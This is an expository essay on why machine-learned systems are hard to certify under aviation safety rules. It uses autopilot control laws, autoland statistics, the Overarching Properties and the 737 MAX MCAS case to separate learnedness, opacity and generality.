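# Learnedness, opacity and generality as separate obstacles to certifying AI

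## How autopilots came to be certifiable

An autopilot moves an aircraft's control surfaces to hold or follow a flight path that the pilot has selected. Civil aviation authorities have certified autopilots for decades, including some that land airliners in fog. Certification is an authority's formal finding that a product meets stated safety requirements for a stated use. Manufacturers now want certification for software built with machine learning, but the existing process suits that software badly. Authorities could certify autopilots because engineers had written control laws that they could analyse, and because the task had clear bounds. By contrast, many modern AI systems get their behaviour from training on data (learnedness), have internals from which an inspector cannot predict what they will do (opacity), and may work across many tasks and surroundings (generality).

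### What a certificate claims

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies large airliners under part 25 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Three of its sections apply most directly to autopilots. Section 25.1301 requires equipment to be of a kind and design appropriate to its intended function, the stated job engineers use to judge whether it works correctly or has failed. Section 25.1309, which the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) revised, requires equipment that matters for safety to perform as intended in the airplane's operating and environmental conditions, and limits how often failures of each severity may occur. Section 25.1329 covers flight guidance systems, including autopilots. These systems must not produce hazardous loads on the airplane or hazardous deviations from the flight path, whether or not they malfunction, assuming the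 pilot begins to correct within a reasonable time.

In *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) summarize the European counterparts of the first two sections as one requirement, that the system should safely perform its intended function under all foreseeable conditions. This is narrower than claiming that the system is safe, because it applies to one function, inside the operating envelope of the flight manual, on an airplane that its operator maintains according to approved procedures.

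### Failure conditions and the one-in-a-billion target

The safety case starts with a list of failure conditions, which are states of the aircraft or its occupants that a failure or error causes or helps to cause. Analysts classify each condition by severity, which determines how rare it must be and how rigorously the manufacturer must develop any system that could contribute to it. The required level of rigor is called the development assurance level, or DAL.

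| Failure condition | Typical effect | Permitted frequency | Average probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the airplane | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; a few serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of margin or rise in crew workload | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
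| Minor | Slight loss of margin | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | No limit | E |

The numbers come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the guidance that accompanies section 25.1309. The strictest one is usually derived from past accident rates. Serious accidents used to occur about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, which gives 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about a hundred potential catastrophic failure conditions and divided this rate equally among them, leaving 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.

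If 1,000 airplanes of one type each fly 60,000 hours, the fleet flies 60 million hours in all. Over that time, a single failure condition would be expected to occur 0.06 times at the catastrophic limit and six times at the hazardous limit.

The FAA treats these figures as aids to engineering judgement and rarely accepts a calculation alone. A separate rule forbids any single failure from leading to a catastrophe, whatever the calculation shows. Designers must assume that any one component or connection will fail during a flight, however reliable it is, and show that the airplane would survive.

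### A control law on one line

Consider an autopilot mode that holds the nose at a chosen angle to the horizon. A simple law for it is:

elevator = K1 × (commanded pitch − actual pitch) − K2 × (pitch rate)

Pitch is positive when the nose is above the horizon, and pitch rate is positive when the nose is rising. Deflection of the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail, is positive here when it pushes the nose up, though many textbooks use the opposite sign. K1 and K2 are positive numbers that the engineers choose. When the nose is below the commanded angle, the first term pushes it up. The second term damps any rotation by opposing it.

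To see how the airplane will respond, the engineers need a model of it. In a very rough one, pitch acceleration equals M × elevator − D × pitch rate, where M measures how strongly the elevator turns the airplane and D how strongly the air resists the turning. Substituting the law into the model gives:

pitch acceleration + (D + M·K2) × pitch rate + M·K1 × pitch = M·K1 × commanded pitch

This is the equation of a weight on a spring with a damper. Disturbances die away if both coefficients, D + M·K2 and M·K1, are positive. How quickly they die away depends on the damping ratio, (D + M·K2) / (2√(M·K1)).

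With illustrative values of M = 2, D = 0.5 and K1 = 2, in radians and seconds, the damping ratio is 0.125 when K2 is zero, and the nose overshoots a newly commanded angle by about two thirds of the change. Setting K2 to 1 raises the ratio to 0.625 and cuts the overshoot to about 8 percent. If a programmer types the second term with the wrong sign, D + M·K2 becomes −1.5, and anyone with the equation can calculate, without flying the aircraft, that the oscillation will grow until something breaks or the pilot intervenes.

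The same algebra covers imperfect hardware. The servo, the motor that moves the elevator, lags behind its command. For a simple lag of τ seconds, a standard algebraic test (the Routh–Hurwitz criterion) gives the condition for stability:

(1 + D·τ) × (D + M·K2) > τ·M·K1

Without the pitch-rate term, the loop becomes unstable once the lag exceeds about 0.13 seconds, but with K2 = 1 it tolerates about 0.9 seconds. The engineers therefore know how much lag is acceptable before they buy the servo. They can also see that, against a steady disturbance equal to one degree of elevator, the nose settles half a degree away from the command, because the law has no term that accumulates the remaining error and removes it.

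A real analysis uses a fuller model that includes the airplane's natural tendency to return to its trimmed angle to the airflow, changes in speed, and the bending of the structure. Engineers repeat the analysis across the range of speeds, altitudes and weights, then check its predictions in flight tests.

### Bounding the harm

Stability analysis covers the control law as written. A failed sensor or jammed servo can still drive the elevator the wrong way, so designers limit the servo's authority, meaning how far or how hard it can move the elevator.

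In the rough model, a fault that drives the elevator L degrees from its trimmed position and holds it there changes the pitch by about 5.8 × L degrees in three seconds, so halving the autopilot's authority halves the upset. With authority limited to one degree, the nose moves about six degrees before a pilot who needs three seconds to react disconnects the system. With five degrees, it moves about 29. The model leaves out the airplane's own stability, which would reduce both figures.

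The FAA lists designed limits on the effects of failure among the standard techniques of fail-safe design. Its rule on flight controls, section 25.671, applies the same thinking by requiring that probable malfunctions have only minor effects and that the pilot can readily counteract them. A limit on an autopilot's authority is attractive because it works regardless of what caused the failure. It restrains the effects of a broken wire or a coding error, even one that nobody foresaw, provided that the limiter itself does not depend on whatever failed.

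Limiting an autopilot's authority provides protection but also leaves it unable to counteract a strong gust. The whole argument also depends on the pilot having enough height and time to take over.

### From requirement to tested code

Failure probabilities make sense for parts that wear out or break at random. A sign error in software is different because it is in every copy from the first day. The FAA defines a mistake in requirements, design or implementation as an error, which may cause a failure but is not itself a failure. Engineers traditionally found errors in simple equipment through exhaustive tests and direct inspection. Complex systems have too many states for that, and testing alone cannot demonstrate the lowest failure rates. The FAA therefore accepts development assurance instead, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors. The more severe the possible harm,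 the more rigorous this work must be.

Two industry standards describe most of this work. ARP4754, from the engineering society SAE International, covers the aircraft and its systems, and DO-178C, from the standards organisation RTCA, covers software. Engineers start from a function of the whole aircraft, divide it among systems, and divide each system's requirements among items of hardware and software. The levels A to E in DO-178C match the five severity classes (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022, *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*), and software in a more severe class has more objectives to meet.

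Traceability means having documented links from each requirement to the design, code and tests that realise it, and back again. Suppose the pitch-hold requirement is "after a step command, overshoot shall not exceed 10 percent". It links to the choice K2 = 1, then to the line of code that computes the elevator command, and then to a test that applies a step and measures the overshoot. An inspector can follow the links from requirement to code to check that the programmers left nothing out, or from code to requirement to see why each line exists. Vidot and colleagues stress the second direction because it lets the developer justify every line of code on board by a requirement.

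Structural coverage measures how much of a program's code and decision logic the tests have exercised, and it reveals problems that the links miss. Testers write tests from the requirements, run them, and look for code that never ran. That code may be unintended functionality, or the requirements or tests may be incomplete.

The measure comes in three strengths. Suppose the software engages the autopilot if the switch is on and the attitude sensor is valid. Statement coverage needs only one test, with both conditions true, to run the engage instruction. Decision coverage needs a second test, in which the autopilot does not engage. The strictest form, modified condition/decision coverage, needs three tests. Testers try both conditions true, then only the switch off, then only the sensor invalid, to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. DO-178C requires this form at level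 A, decision coverage at level B and statement coverage at level C. At level D it requires none of them, and it also drops the objectives for detailed, low-level requirements.

None of these activities measures how often the software will fail. A manufacturer that meets every level A objective has shown that it specified, built, reviewed and tested the program with great care. It is a judgement that such a program is fit for a function whose failure would be catastrophic. Aviation's safety record supports that judgement but doesn't show how much each activity contributes. The judgement is easier to accept when a reviewer can read the control law and work out what it does.

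### Landing by statistics

The argument from limited authority is weaker for automatic landing, because a pilot a few metres above the runway has almost no time to recover from a fault. The landing also depends on things designers cannot control, such as gusts and small errors in the radio beams that guide the airplane down. Equations can show that the control loop is stable, but they do not directly show how often the wheels will touch down in the wrong place.

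Regulators accepted statistical standards early on. The FAA's *Automatic Landing Systems* (1968) called for about 95 percent of landings (two sigma) to bring the airplane's centreline down within 27 feet of the runway centreline, and for the same share of touchdown points to fall within a 1,500-foot length of runway. Applicants had to account for headwinds of up to 25 knots, crosswinds of up to 15 knots and moderate turbulence. They could show compliance by computer analysis, verified by flight demonstrations.

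Today's criteria concern much rarer events. In the FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing*, each of the following may have a probability of at most one in a million under fault-free conditions:

- touching down less than 200 feet beyond the runway threshold;
- touching down more than 2,700 feet beyond it;
- touching down with the outboard landing gear more than 70 feet from the centreline of a runway 150 feet wide.

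European and American rules share this touchdown box, according to *Flight Technical Error Evaluations for GBAS* (2018), a paper on a satellite-based landing aid.

The gap between the old limit on spread and the new limit on the tail is larger than it looks. An airplane whose outermost wheels are 20 feet from its own centreline can land up to 50 feet to either side of the runway centreline before a wheel exceeds the 70-foot limit. A two-sigma limit of 27 feet means a standard deviation of 13.5 feet. If landings are normally distributed around the runway centreline, about two in ten thousand would then exceed the 70-foot limit. Reducing that to one in a million requires a standard deviation of about 10 feet.

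No manufacturer can fly enough landings to observe such a rate, so applicants use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer simulates the approach many times, drawing the wind, turbulence, landing weight, centre of gravity, approach speed and guidance errors from their expected distributions each time. Analysts usually fit a normal curve to the resulting touchdown points, according to *Flight Technical Error Evaluations for GBAS*. This assumes that the points are normally distributed, and the assumption matters most in the tails, where there are the fewest simulated landings.

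A simulated landing counts as evidence only if the simulated airplane behaves like the real one. Autopilot designers had a great advantage here because the equations of motion are known physics, and wind tunnels and flight tests supply the aerodynamic coefficients. The FAA asks applicants to validate a simulation of landings at high-elevation airports by comparing each phase (approach, flare, touchdown and rollout) with recordings of about 10 to 15 real landings.

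It also limits how far simulation can extend approval above the elevation used in the flight tests. With a validated simulation, a successful demonstration at an airport 1,000 feet above sea level can support approval up to 6,000 feet, and one at 5,000 feet can support approval up to 8,000. At 11,000 feet, simulation can no longer extend the approval, and the applicant must demonstrate the landing at the elevation for which it wants approval.

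Faults need a separate argument. The FAA requires any malfunction that prevents both a safe landing and a safe go-around to be extremely improbable. If a warning allows the pilot to step in, the malfunction need only be extremely remote. For landings in the lowest visibility, manufacturers may build "fail-operational" systems, which can complete the landing after any single component fails. These systems rely on redundancy for the protection that the autopilot's limited authority and an alert pilot provide at altitude.

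Simulation was an acceptable substitute for test flights because automatic landing is limited in scope. It begins on final approach and ends on a runway, there are few kinds of disturbance, and engineers have measured how most of them vary.

### Intent, correctness and innocuity

The certification chain has many parts, and most of them assume conventional software. To compare it with other ways of building a system, it helps to ask what the parts are for. The FAA sponsored a workshop on that question in December 2015, and the group that grew out of it reduced the purposes of assurance to three "Overarching Properties". Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, sets them out:

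- Intent: the written definition of what the system should do is correct and complete, measured against what its stakeholders, including safety analysts and regulators, need.
- Correctness: the system does what that definition requires under foreseeable operating conditions, abnormal ones included.
- Innocuity: any part of the system that the definition does not require has no unacceptable impact on safety.

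A program can have one of these properties without another. For example, a program that perfectly follows a faulty specification has correctness without intent. Innocuity matters because engineers often reuse components that contain more than the new job needs.

The pitch-hold mode has evidence for each property. Pilots and safety analysts review the requirements to establish intent. The stability analysis, the tests and the trace to the code support correctness. The case for innocuity rests on structural coverage, which finds code that no requirement explains, and on the authority limit, which restricts what such code could do.

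The three properties are a proposal, not official guidance. Holloway acknowledges the main uncertainty, which is that nobody has conclusively demonstrated the assumption that a product with all three deserves approval. The group also had trouble turning the properties into a checklist. Case studies in 2018 exposed deficiencies in its draft criteria, and it moved towards requiring an explicit argument for each product.

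Even so, the properties are a good standard for judging AI, because they do not depend on readable source code or any particular method of development. Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, describe them as a new expression of long-established principles and list case studies, including an autopilot and several neural networks. In one, a network monitored the health of an aircraft battery. The analysts could establish innocuity but could not fully demonstrate intent or correctness, because they could not show that the data adequately represented the conditions of use.

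### What a neural network is

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and a constant, applies a simple non-linear step to the sum, and passes the output to the next layer. The pitch-hold law is almost such a unit, with two inputs (pitch error and pitch rate) and two weights (K1 and −K2). A large network has millions or billions of weights, and its non-linear steps let it represent relationships far more complicated than a weighted sum, such as the one between the pixels of a camera image and the position of a runway.

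Engineers chose K1 and K2 by solving an equation, whereas a training algorithm sets the weights of a network. In the most common form of training, developers collect examples labeled with the right answers. The algorithm repeatedly compares the network's outputs with those answers and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The developers then measure performance on examples they kept out of training.

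Some systems keep adjusting their weights in service. Most proposals for aircraft instead use a frozen model, whose parameters do not change after training. Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023) point out in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* that if the code running the model is also deterministic, the model is a fixed function from inputs to outputs. The same input then produces the same output on every flight, and the authority examines the same network that is used in flight.

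## What the three properties are and whether they come apart

Authorities find even a frozen network hard to certify. Engineers give several reasons, often together: training shaped its behaviour, nobody can read it, and it has to handle too wide a range of situations. If these properties can occur separately, a method that deals with one may leave the others in place, and a single remedy might not be enough.

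### Learnedness

A system is learned if training data, rather than a written specification, determines its behaviour. One rough test is whether an engineer could rebuild the system from its requirements without the data. An engineer could rebuild the pitch-hold law, because the overshoot requirement and a model of the airplane are enough to choose K2 again. But the requirement "report the position of the runway" is not enough to rebuild a network that finds runways in camera images, because only the training images contained the information about which patterns of pixels are runways.

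Ordinary engineering also uses data. Engineers have to measure M and D, the coefficients in the rough model of the airplane. The autopilot still isn't learned, because physics supplies the form of the equation, each number stands for something measurable, and engineers can check the result against a requirement. The boundary is a matter of degree, and some systems are hard to classify. For example, one version of ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems, uses a network that developers trained to copy a table they had already computed.

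The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, distinguishes "learned AI", which is static in operation, from "learning AI", which keeps changing while in use. A manufacturer can finish the safety assurance of learned AI before release. It may also collect data in service and train an update, but it has to assure each new version. Nobody can qualify every version of a learning AI, so the assurance has to cover the learning process itself. The FAA treats that as a research topic and thinks it may need new regulations, perhaps with recurrent certification. The industry is starting with learned AI, which is easier to assure. The Air Current describes the first version of ARP6983, a standard for aircraft products that contain machine learning, as limited to frozen models trained on labeled examples.

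Learnedness is also different from randomness. The FAA defines learned AI as fixed and deterministic, but elsewhere in the same roadmap it refers to the "stochastic nature of AI". The two descriptions fit different stages. Training usually starts from random weights and uses the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different networks. Once frozen, each network always gives the same output for the same input. Language models usually pick each next word partly at random, but the operator can turn this off. The Monte Carlo simulations behind automatic landing are random by design but not learned.

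Autonomy, the extent to which a system acts without a person's approval, is another separate property. An autopilot landing in fog has far more of it than a language model that drafts letters for a clerk to correct. More autonomy generally makes failures more severe and so raises the required development assurance level. It also shifts responsibility from the operator to the designer. The FAA says that AI may have control authority over a flight function but is never accountable for it.

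### Opacity

Philosophers developed the idea of opacity for computer simulations before applying it to neural networks. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every epistemically relevant element of it. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know all those elements. Humphreys holds that most simulations are essentially opaque to humans because they run too many steps too fast for any person or group to follow.

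Ordinary opacity in this sense is common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) points out that the way a printer binds books is opaque to most people who read them. Whether a process is opaque therefore depends on the person. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, makes this more practical by asking whether the decision-maker or responsible agent can follow the steps in time. A certification engineer has months or years to do so, while a pilot may have seconds.

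The weak point of the definition is the term "epistemically relevant". In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) presents the problem as a dilemma. If the elements are large, such as the solution of the equations at one moment, there are few enough for a scientist to know them all, so the simulation isn't opaque. If they are single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful whether each one matters. Durán and Formanek had proposed a repair in 2018, which Beisbart restates as the test that a computation is opaque if nobody can check its correctness by hand.

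The repair doesn't suit a certifier. A flight computer that evaluates the pitch-hold law 50 times a second does so 180,000 times an hour, and no one will ever check those results by hand. Under the repair, the law would therefore count as opaque, although an engineer can calculate its overshoot in a few minutes. Beisbart's own proposal is better. It measures a method's opacity by how difficult it is for humans to know and understand why its outcomes arise. He wrote it for simulations, but it applies easily to autopilots, and it allows for degrees of opacity.

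Some opacity comes from people rather than from the machine. In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity in machine learning. Companies or states may keep an algorithm secret, the people looking at it may lack the technical skill to read it, or mathematical optimization over very many dimensions may not match the way humans reason. An authority can deal with secrecy by demanding the files and with lack of skill by hiring specialists, but the mismatch remains even when an expert can see every weight.

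Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, concentrates on the difficulties that defeat even skilled creators and users, and separates three kinds of transparency:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm that the whole program carries out.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code brings that algorithm about.
- Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in a particular run, on particular hardware and data.

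Any of the three properties can occur without the others. For instance, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a telescope carried by a balloon, and reading the code will not reveal the flips. This is a failure of run transparency, and engineers address it with hardware that resists or repairs the flips.

A neural network is unusual in that so much of it can be inspected without making it any easier to understand. The code that runs it may be short, and all the weights are available. Creel grants that for a smaller network one could trace every unit's response to a new image and so predict the classification. The tracing would not explain why the network classified the image correctly, or how much each unit contributed. The learned algorithm lacks functional transparency, even though the training algorithm may be fully understood.

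The kind of opacity that matters most to a certifier is when a competent inspector can see all of a system's internals but still can't use them to predict or justify its behaviour. To predict behaviour, the certifier needs statements about whole classes of input, such as "the overshoot never exceeds 10 percent, whatever the commanded change". The equation for pitch hold provides such statements, at least where the rough model applies. Running a network gives its output for only one input at a time, and a grey image of a million pixels with 256 possible levels each can take about 10 to the power of 2.4 million different values. To justify behaviour, the certifier needs to show why the output is the right one.

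Some philosophers doubt that reliance on a system requires any of this. Durán and Formanek defend "computational reliabilism", the view that we may trust the results of a process that reliably produces correct ones, even if we can't see why it does. Tests, expert competence and a record of success can all indicate reliability. This is a reasonable account of much scientific practice, and aviation uses something like it for pilots. But it is hard to apply to the most severe failures in the table. Sixty million flight hours without a failure, the whole life of the imaginary fleet in the previous section, would support a failure rate below about 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour with 95 percent confidence, which is fifty times too high for a catastrophic failure condition. Alvarado, whose objections the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, adds that opacity matters most when someone is trying to find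 out how a device fails, and a success rate gives little help with that.

Opacity often comes from complexity, but the two are not the same. Facchini and Termine describe a "received view" among researchers on explainable AI, in which opacity is a by-product of a model's complexity and of its sub-symbolic form, meaning that its parts do not stand for anything we have a name for. But a large program can be manageable if it divides into parts that people can check separately, and a tiny program can be hard to predict. Rule 110, for example, updates a row of cells, each on or off, by looking up the state of each cell and its two neighbours in a table with eight entries. The mathematician Matthew Cook proved that this rule can carry out any computation a computer can, so there is no general shortcut for working out what a given starting row will eventually do.

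### Generality

A system can be general in the range of tasks it performs or in the range of environments it works in. A pedestrian detector for cars has a narrow task but a very wide range of environments, since it must work in snow, at dusk and beside a carnival. A robot arm that cooks, sorts and assembles inside one closed cell has a broad range of tasks in a narrow environment. Aviation regulators limit the two separately, using the intended function for tasks and the operating envelope for environments. In automated driving and machine learning, engineers usually call the stated conditions in which a system is designed to work its operational design domain (ODD).

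Software tools show why it is easy to misjudge breadth. A compiler translates programs that people write into instructions that a processor can execute. CompCert, a compiler for the language C whose development Xavier Leroy led, accepts programs for any purpose, from games to flight control. It nevertheless has a single task with a single standard of correctness, and its developers proved with a computer-checked proof that it meets that standard:

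if CompCert translates S into T without reporting an error, and S has well-defined behaviour, then every behaviour of T is one that S allows.

The one-line statement covers infinitely many programs. In 2011 a group at the University of Utah used about six years of processor time to test CompCert on random programs. They found errors in every compiler they tested, but none in the parts of CompCert that the proof covered.

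The seL4 kernel is similar. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls which memory and devices every other program may use. Engineers can build almost anything on top of seL4, but its own duties are few. In 2009, a team in Australia proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C do what a formal specification requires. The proof was some 200,000 lines long, and the project took about 20 person-years. The proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and several hundred lines of assembly code were correct.

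A wide range of uses does not by itself prevent certification. Users of CompCert and seL4 specify what their own programs should do, and an authority can check each program against its intended function. Certification becomes difficult when no one can state a condition for correct behaviour that covers all the tasks and environments.

### Eight combinations

Three properties, each present or absent, give eight combinations. If the properties are independent of each other, each combination should be possible.

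| Learned | Opaque | General | Example | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Pitch-hold autopilot | Clear case |
| Yes | No | No | Small decision tree | Good, while the tree stays small |
| No | Yes | No | Old single-purpose code that nobody understands | Good |
| No | No | Yes | CompCert, seL4 | Doubtful: many uses, one closed specification |
| Yes | Yes | No | Network that finds a runway in images | Clear case |
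| No | Yes | Yes | Cyc, a collection of millions of facts and rules, largely hand-written | Fair: each rule is readable, the whole is not |
| Yes | No | Yes | None known | Empty in practice |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Frontier language model | Clear case |

A decision tree is a set of nested yes-or-no questions. Suppose engineers train one on recorded approaches to warn pilots of a likely hard landing. Its three successive questions, about sink rate, airspeed and height, give at most eight outcomes. A reviewer can read the whole tree in a minute and see, for example, that it warns when the sink rate is above 1,040 feet per minute close to the ground. The figure of 1,040 comes from where the recorded landings happened to divide, not from a requirement, and another airline's records might have given 900.

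The tree is thus both learned and readable. In its roadmap, the FAA explains why training breaks the links from requirements to implementation, using the example of a large neural network with thousands of weights that nobody can trace to higher-level requirements. With the small tree, engineers could restore the link by working backwards: they could read the rule, decide whether 1,040 is acceptable, and adopt it as a requirement. Some of the trouble that the FAA attributes to learning is therefore due to opacity. The repair stops working as the tree grows, since each extra layer of questions can double the number of outcomes, and a tree with 20 layers can have more than a million.

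Hand-written code can be just as unreadable. Creel's main example, taken from Lenhard and Winsberg, is the climate model. Over the years programmers join together sub-models of the atmosphere, oceans, ice and vegetation, and add "kludges", local fixes that make the program work but have no theoretical justification. People wrote every line, but nobody can say exactly what algorithm the whole program carries out. Errors can survive for a long time in large scientific programs. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey compared the outputs of two standard cosmology packages, CLASS and CAMB, and found coding errors that the field had not noticed.

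Some hand-written code, like learned systems, lacks adequate written requirements, so an engineer who lost the code could not rebuild it from them. Traceability and structural coverage exist partly to keep such code off aircraft.

Frontier language models, the most capable systems that developers train on large amounts of text, are learned, opaque and general. They are more general than CompCert, even though much of their training has one exactly defined goal, predicting the next piece of text. That goal measures agreement with the training text. It doesn't define a correct legal summary or safe advice to a pilot, and no one has a formula that defines both. A user's request also usually leaves much of the specification open, and the model's output depends on how training has led it to fill the gaps.

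### Could a system be learned, general and readable?

Near misses are easier to find than a real example of a system that is learned and general but readable. Symbolic regression, a method that searches for short formulas that fit a set of measurements, can produce a law that people can read and that holds in many environments. Kepler did something like this by hand when he derived his laws of planetary motion from Tycho Brahe's observations. But such a law still performs only one task. A language model can also write a short control program for engineers to review, but the program is narrow, and the general model that wrote it remains opaque. Human pilots are learned and general, but they are opaque too.

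There is a rough argument that the combination will stay rare. Competence at many unrelated tasks takes a lot of information, and people can read only a limited amount. A thousand-page specification with 3,000 characters per page is about 3 megabytes. A model with 100 billion two-byte weights is 200 gigabytes, the size of about 67,000 such specifications.

If the weights were highly redundant, a much shorter description might exist, and no theorem rules that out for broadly competent systems in general. Even a long description can be reviewable. Teams can review the millions of lines of software in a modern airliner because the code is divided into parts with stated functions, but training does not usually produce such a division. The empty cell therefore seems to result from present methods, and perhaps from the world's untidiness, rather than from a logical contradiction.

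### Logical, causal and remedial separability

The three properties are separable in the logical sense if each can occur without the others. The small tree and the old code show this for learnedness and opacity. The case for generality is less certain, because CompCert and seL4 are general only in their uses, and a stricter critic could refuse to count them. Even so, the definition of generality includes neither training nor unreadable internals.

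Generality tends to lead to learnedness, and both tend to lead to opacity. Developers turn to training mostly when they can't write the specification, often because the system must handle a wide range of tasks or environments. The usual measure of training error doesn't favour weights that people can understand, and wider competence generally requires a larger model, which tends to be harder to understand. This is why the three properties so often occur in the same product and why people treat them as one.

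For an engineer, the most important question is whether fixing one property leaves the others in place. Limiting a runway detector to a single airport would narrow its environment, but its weights would be no easier to read. If researchers found a way to read those weights, they would know what the network does but would still have to establish whether the training images represented the approaches it will meet. Fixing one property can still help somewhat with another. A narrower task may allow a smaller and more readable model, and a readable model may let engineers write the missing requirements afterwards, as with the 1,040-foot rule. These gains depend on the case.

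### MCAS, a failure with none of the three

A system that is hand-written, readable and narrow can still be deadly. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, was a flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX. Engineers wrote its logic, which was short and did one thing. MCAS turned the horizontal stabilizer, the large surface at the tail, to push the nose down when the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The FAA certified the airplane in 2017. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, and both crashed, killing all 346 people aboard.

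The dangerous features of MCAS were clear from its design. It relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor and was too aggressive, according to AVweb's *Review Panel*, which reports an international panel's findings. Each activation could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, but MCAS could activate again after the pilots had trimmed against it, so the total movement had no effective limit. Two activations without correction would use up nearly all of the stabilizer's nose-down travel, which was just under five degrees. Anyone who had the logic could work this out, just as anyone with the pitch-hold equation can find the effect of a wrong sign.

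The FAA's reviewers lacked complete information about MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that the certification documents did not evaluate MCAS as a complete and integrated function, as Reuters reported. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* adds that Boeing's description lacked full details of when MCAS would activate and how far it could push the nose down. Boeing had raised that limit from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 during development and had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. In Burrell's terms, this opacity was closer to secrecy than to a mismatch with human reasoning, and full disclosure would have removed it.

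On these flights the software did what its requirements called for. In terms of Holloway's Overarching Properties, it had correctness but not intent. Boeing had classed an unintended activation in normal flight as a major failure condition because it assumed pilots would recognize it and respond within seconds. The rule that no single failure may lead to a catastrophe therefore did not prevent Boeing from relying on one sensor. The panel criticized Boeing's design assumptions and found that the certification process lacked a unified top-down development and evaluation, according to Fox Business' *FAA approved Boeing's 737 Max but failed to properly review it*.

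Analysable control laws are still useful, and MCAS is one failure among a great many such systems that have flown safely. But MCAS does undermine the idea that an analysable law and a bounded task are enough. They let people ask exact questions and get exact answers, but someone still has to ask about the right system and the right failure. A neural network that was perfectly readable and confined to one job would need the same scrutiny.

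Because MCAS was readable, engineers could identify the faulty logic and change it, though too late to prevent the second crash. The redesigned MCAS compares two sensors, activates only once for each event, and cannot move the stabilizer further than the pilots can counteract with the control column. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), the board that reviewed the new design also examined the analysis behind it. The board accepted Boeing's explanation of how the hazard assessments for the whole airplane and for its systems formed a top-down analysis, which a bottom-up analysis of failures then verified.

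## Learnedness: behaviour that comes from data

MCAS did what its written requirements called for, and the requirements were wrong. With a learned system the trouble often starts earlier, because nobody can write requirements detailed enough to compare the system with. A common argument concludes that ordinary assurance therefore cannot work:

1. Assurance compares a system with its requirements.
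2. For many learned functions, nobody can write a complete requirement.
3. Training data stand in for the part that is missing.
4. The data are a finite sample of the situations the system will meet.
5. Traceability and requirements-based testing therefore have nothing to refer to.

The bodies that write aviation standards hold a version of this view. SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. The committee's statement of concerns, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), set out what a new standard would have to add to the existing ones. A later presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), condenses the concerns into three gaps: developers work from data instead of engineering knowledge, people cannot directly understand the resulting design, and nobody can trace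 its details directly to functional needs. The second gap is opacity. The other two come mainly from learnedness and would still be problems for a certifier if the network were small enough to read.

### Writing a requirement for a runway

The premise that assurance compares a system with its requirements is close to a definition. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues at NASA, 2024) defines evidence as material that helps to confirm that a product meets its requirements. But the premise leaves open how detailed the requirements must be. Automatic landing already has to meet a broad requirement, the touchdown box, which applicants test statistically. Kyle Ford of the avionics maker Collins Aerospace thinks this kind of check is what matters. At an industry panel described in *Certifying the Future*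 (Evans, 2025), he said that engineers verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, however they implemented it.

Whether he is right depends on which part of the requirement is missing. Consider a network that receives a camera image and reports where the runway is. An engineer could write:

"When a runway is in view, report the aircraft's lateral distance from its centreline to within 2 metres."

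This is a good requirement because anyone can check it on a flight where a separate instrument measures the true distance. However, it describes the right answer in terms of the world, so a programmer would still not know how to compute that answer from the pixels.

The engineer could try to add that part. But the definition "A runway is a long strip of pavement with white markings" includes some roads and excludes grass strips and snow-covered runways. Survey coordinates help a little, because ordinary geometry can convert the positions of the runway's corners and the camera into the location of each corner in the image. The network has to do the reverse, working from an image that may show worn paint, glare on wet asphalt, the shadow of a hangar or an insect on the lens. Each of these would need its own rule, and the rules would have to define "paint" and "shadow" in terms of pixel values.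 Programmers did write vision software this way before machine learning took over. Programs that look for long straight edges converging towards the horizon can find a clean runway in good light, but nobody has a set of rules that covers the other conditions.

So an engineer can write down what the right answer is, but not how to get it from the image. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) makes a similar point in a paper for aviation regulators in Asia and the Pacific, saying that developers may find it hard to describe learned behaviour fully by breaking requirements down into more detailed ones. The certifier loses the intermediate steps between requirement and code. For the runway network, there is nothing between the requirement "within 2 metres" and a file of weights.

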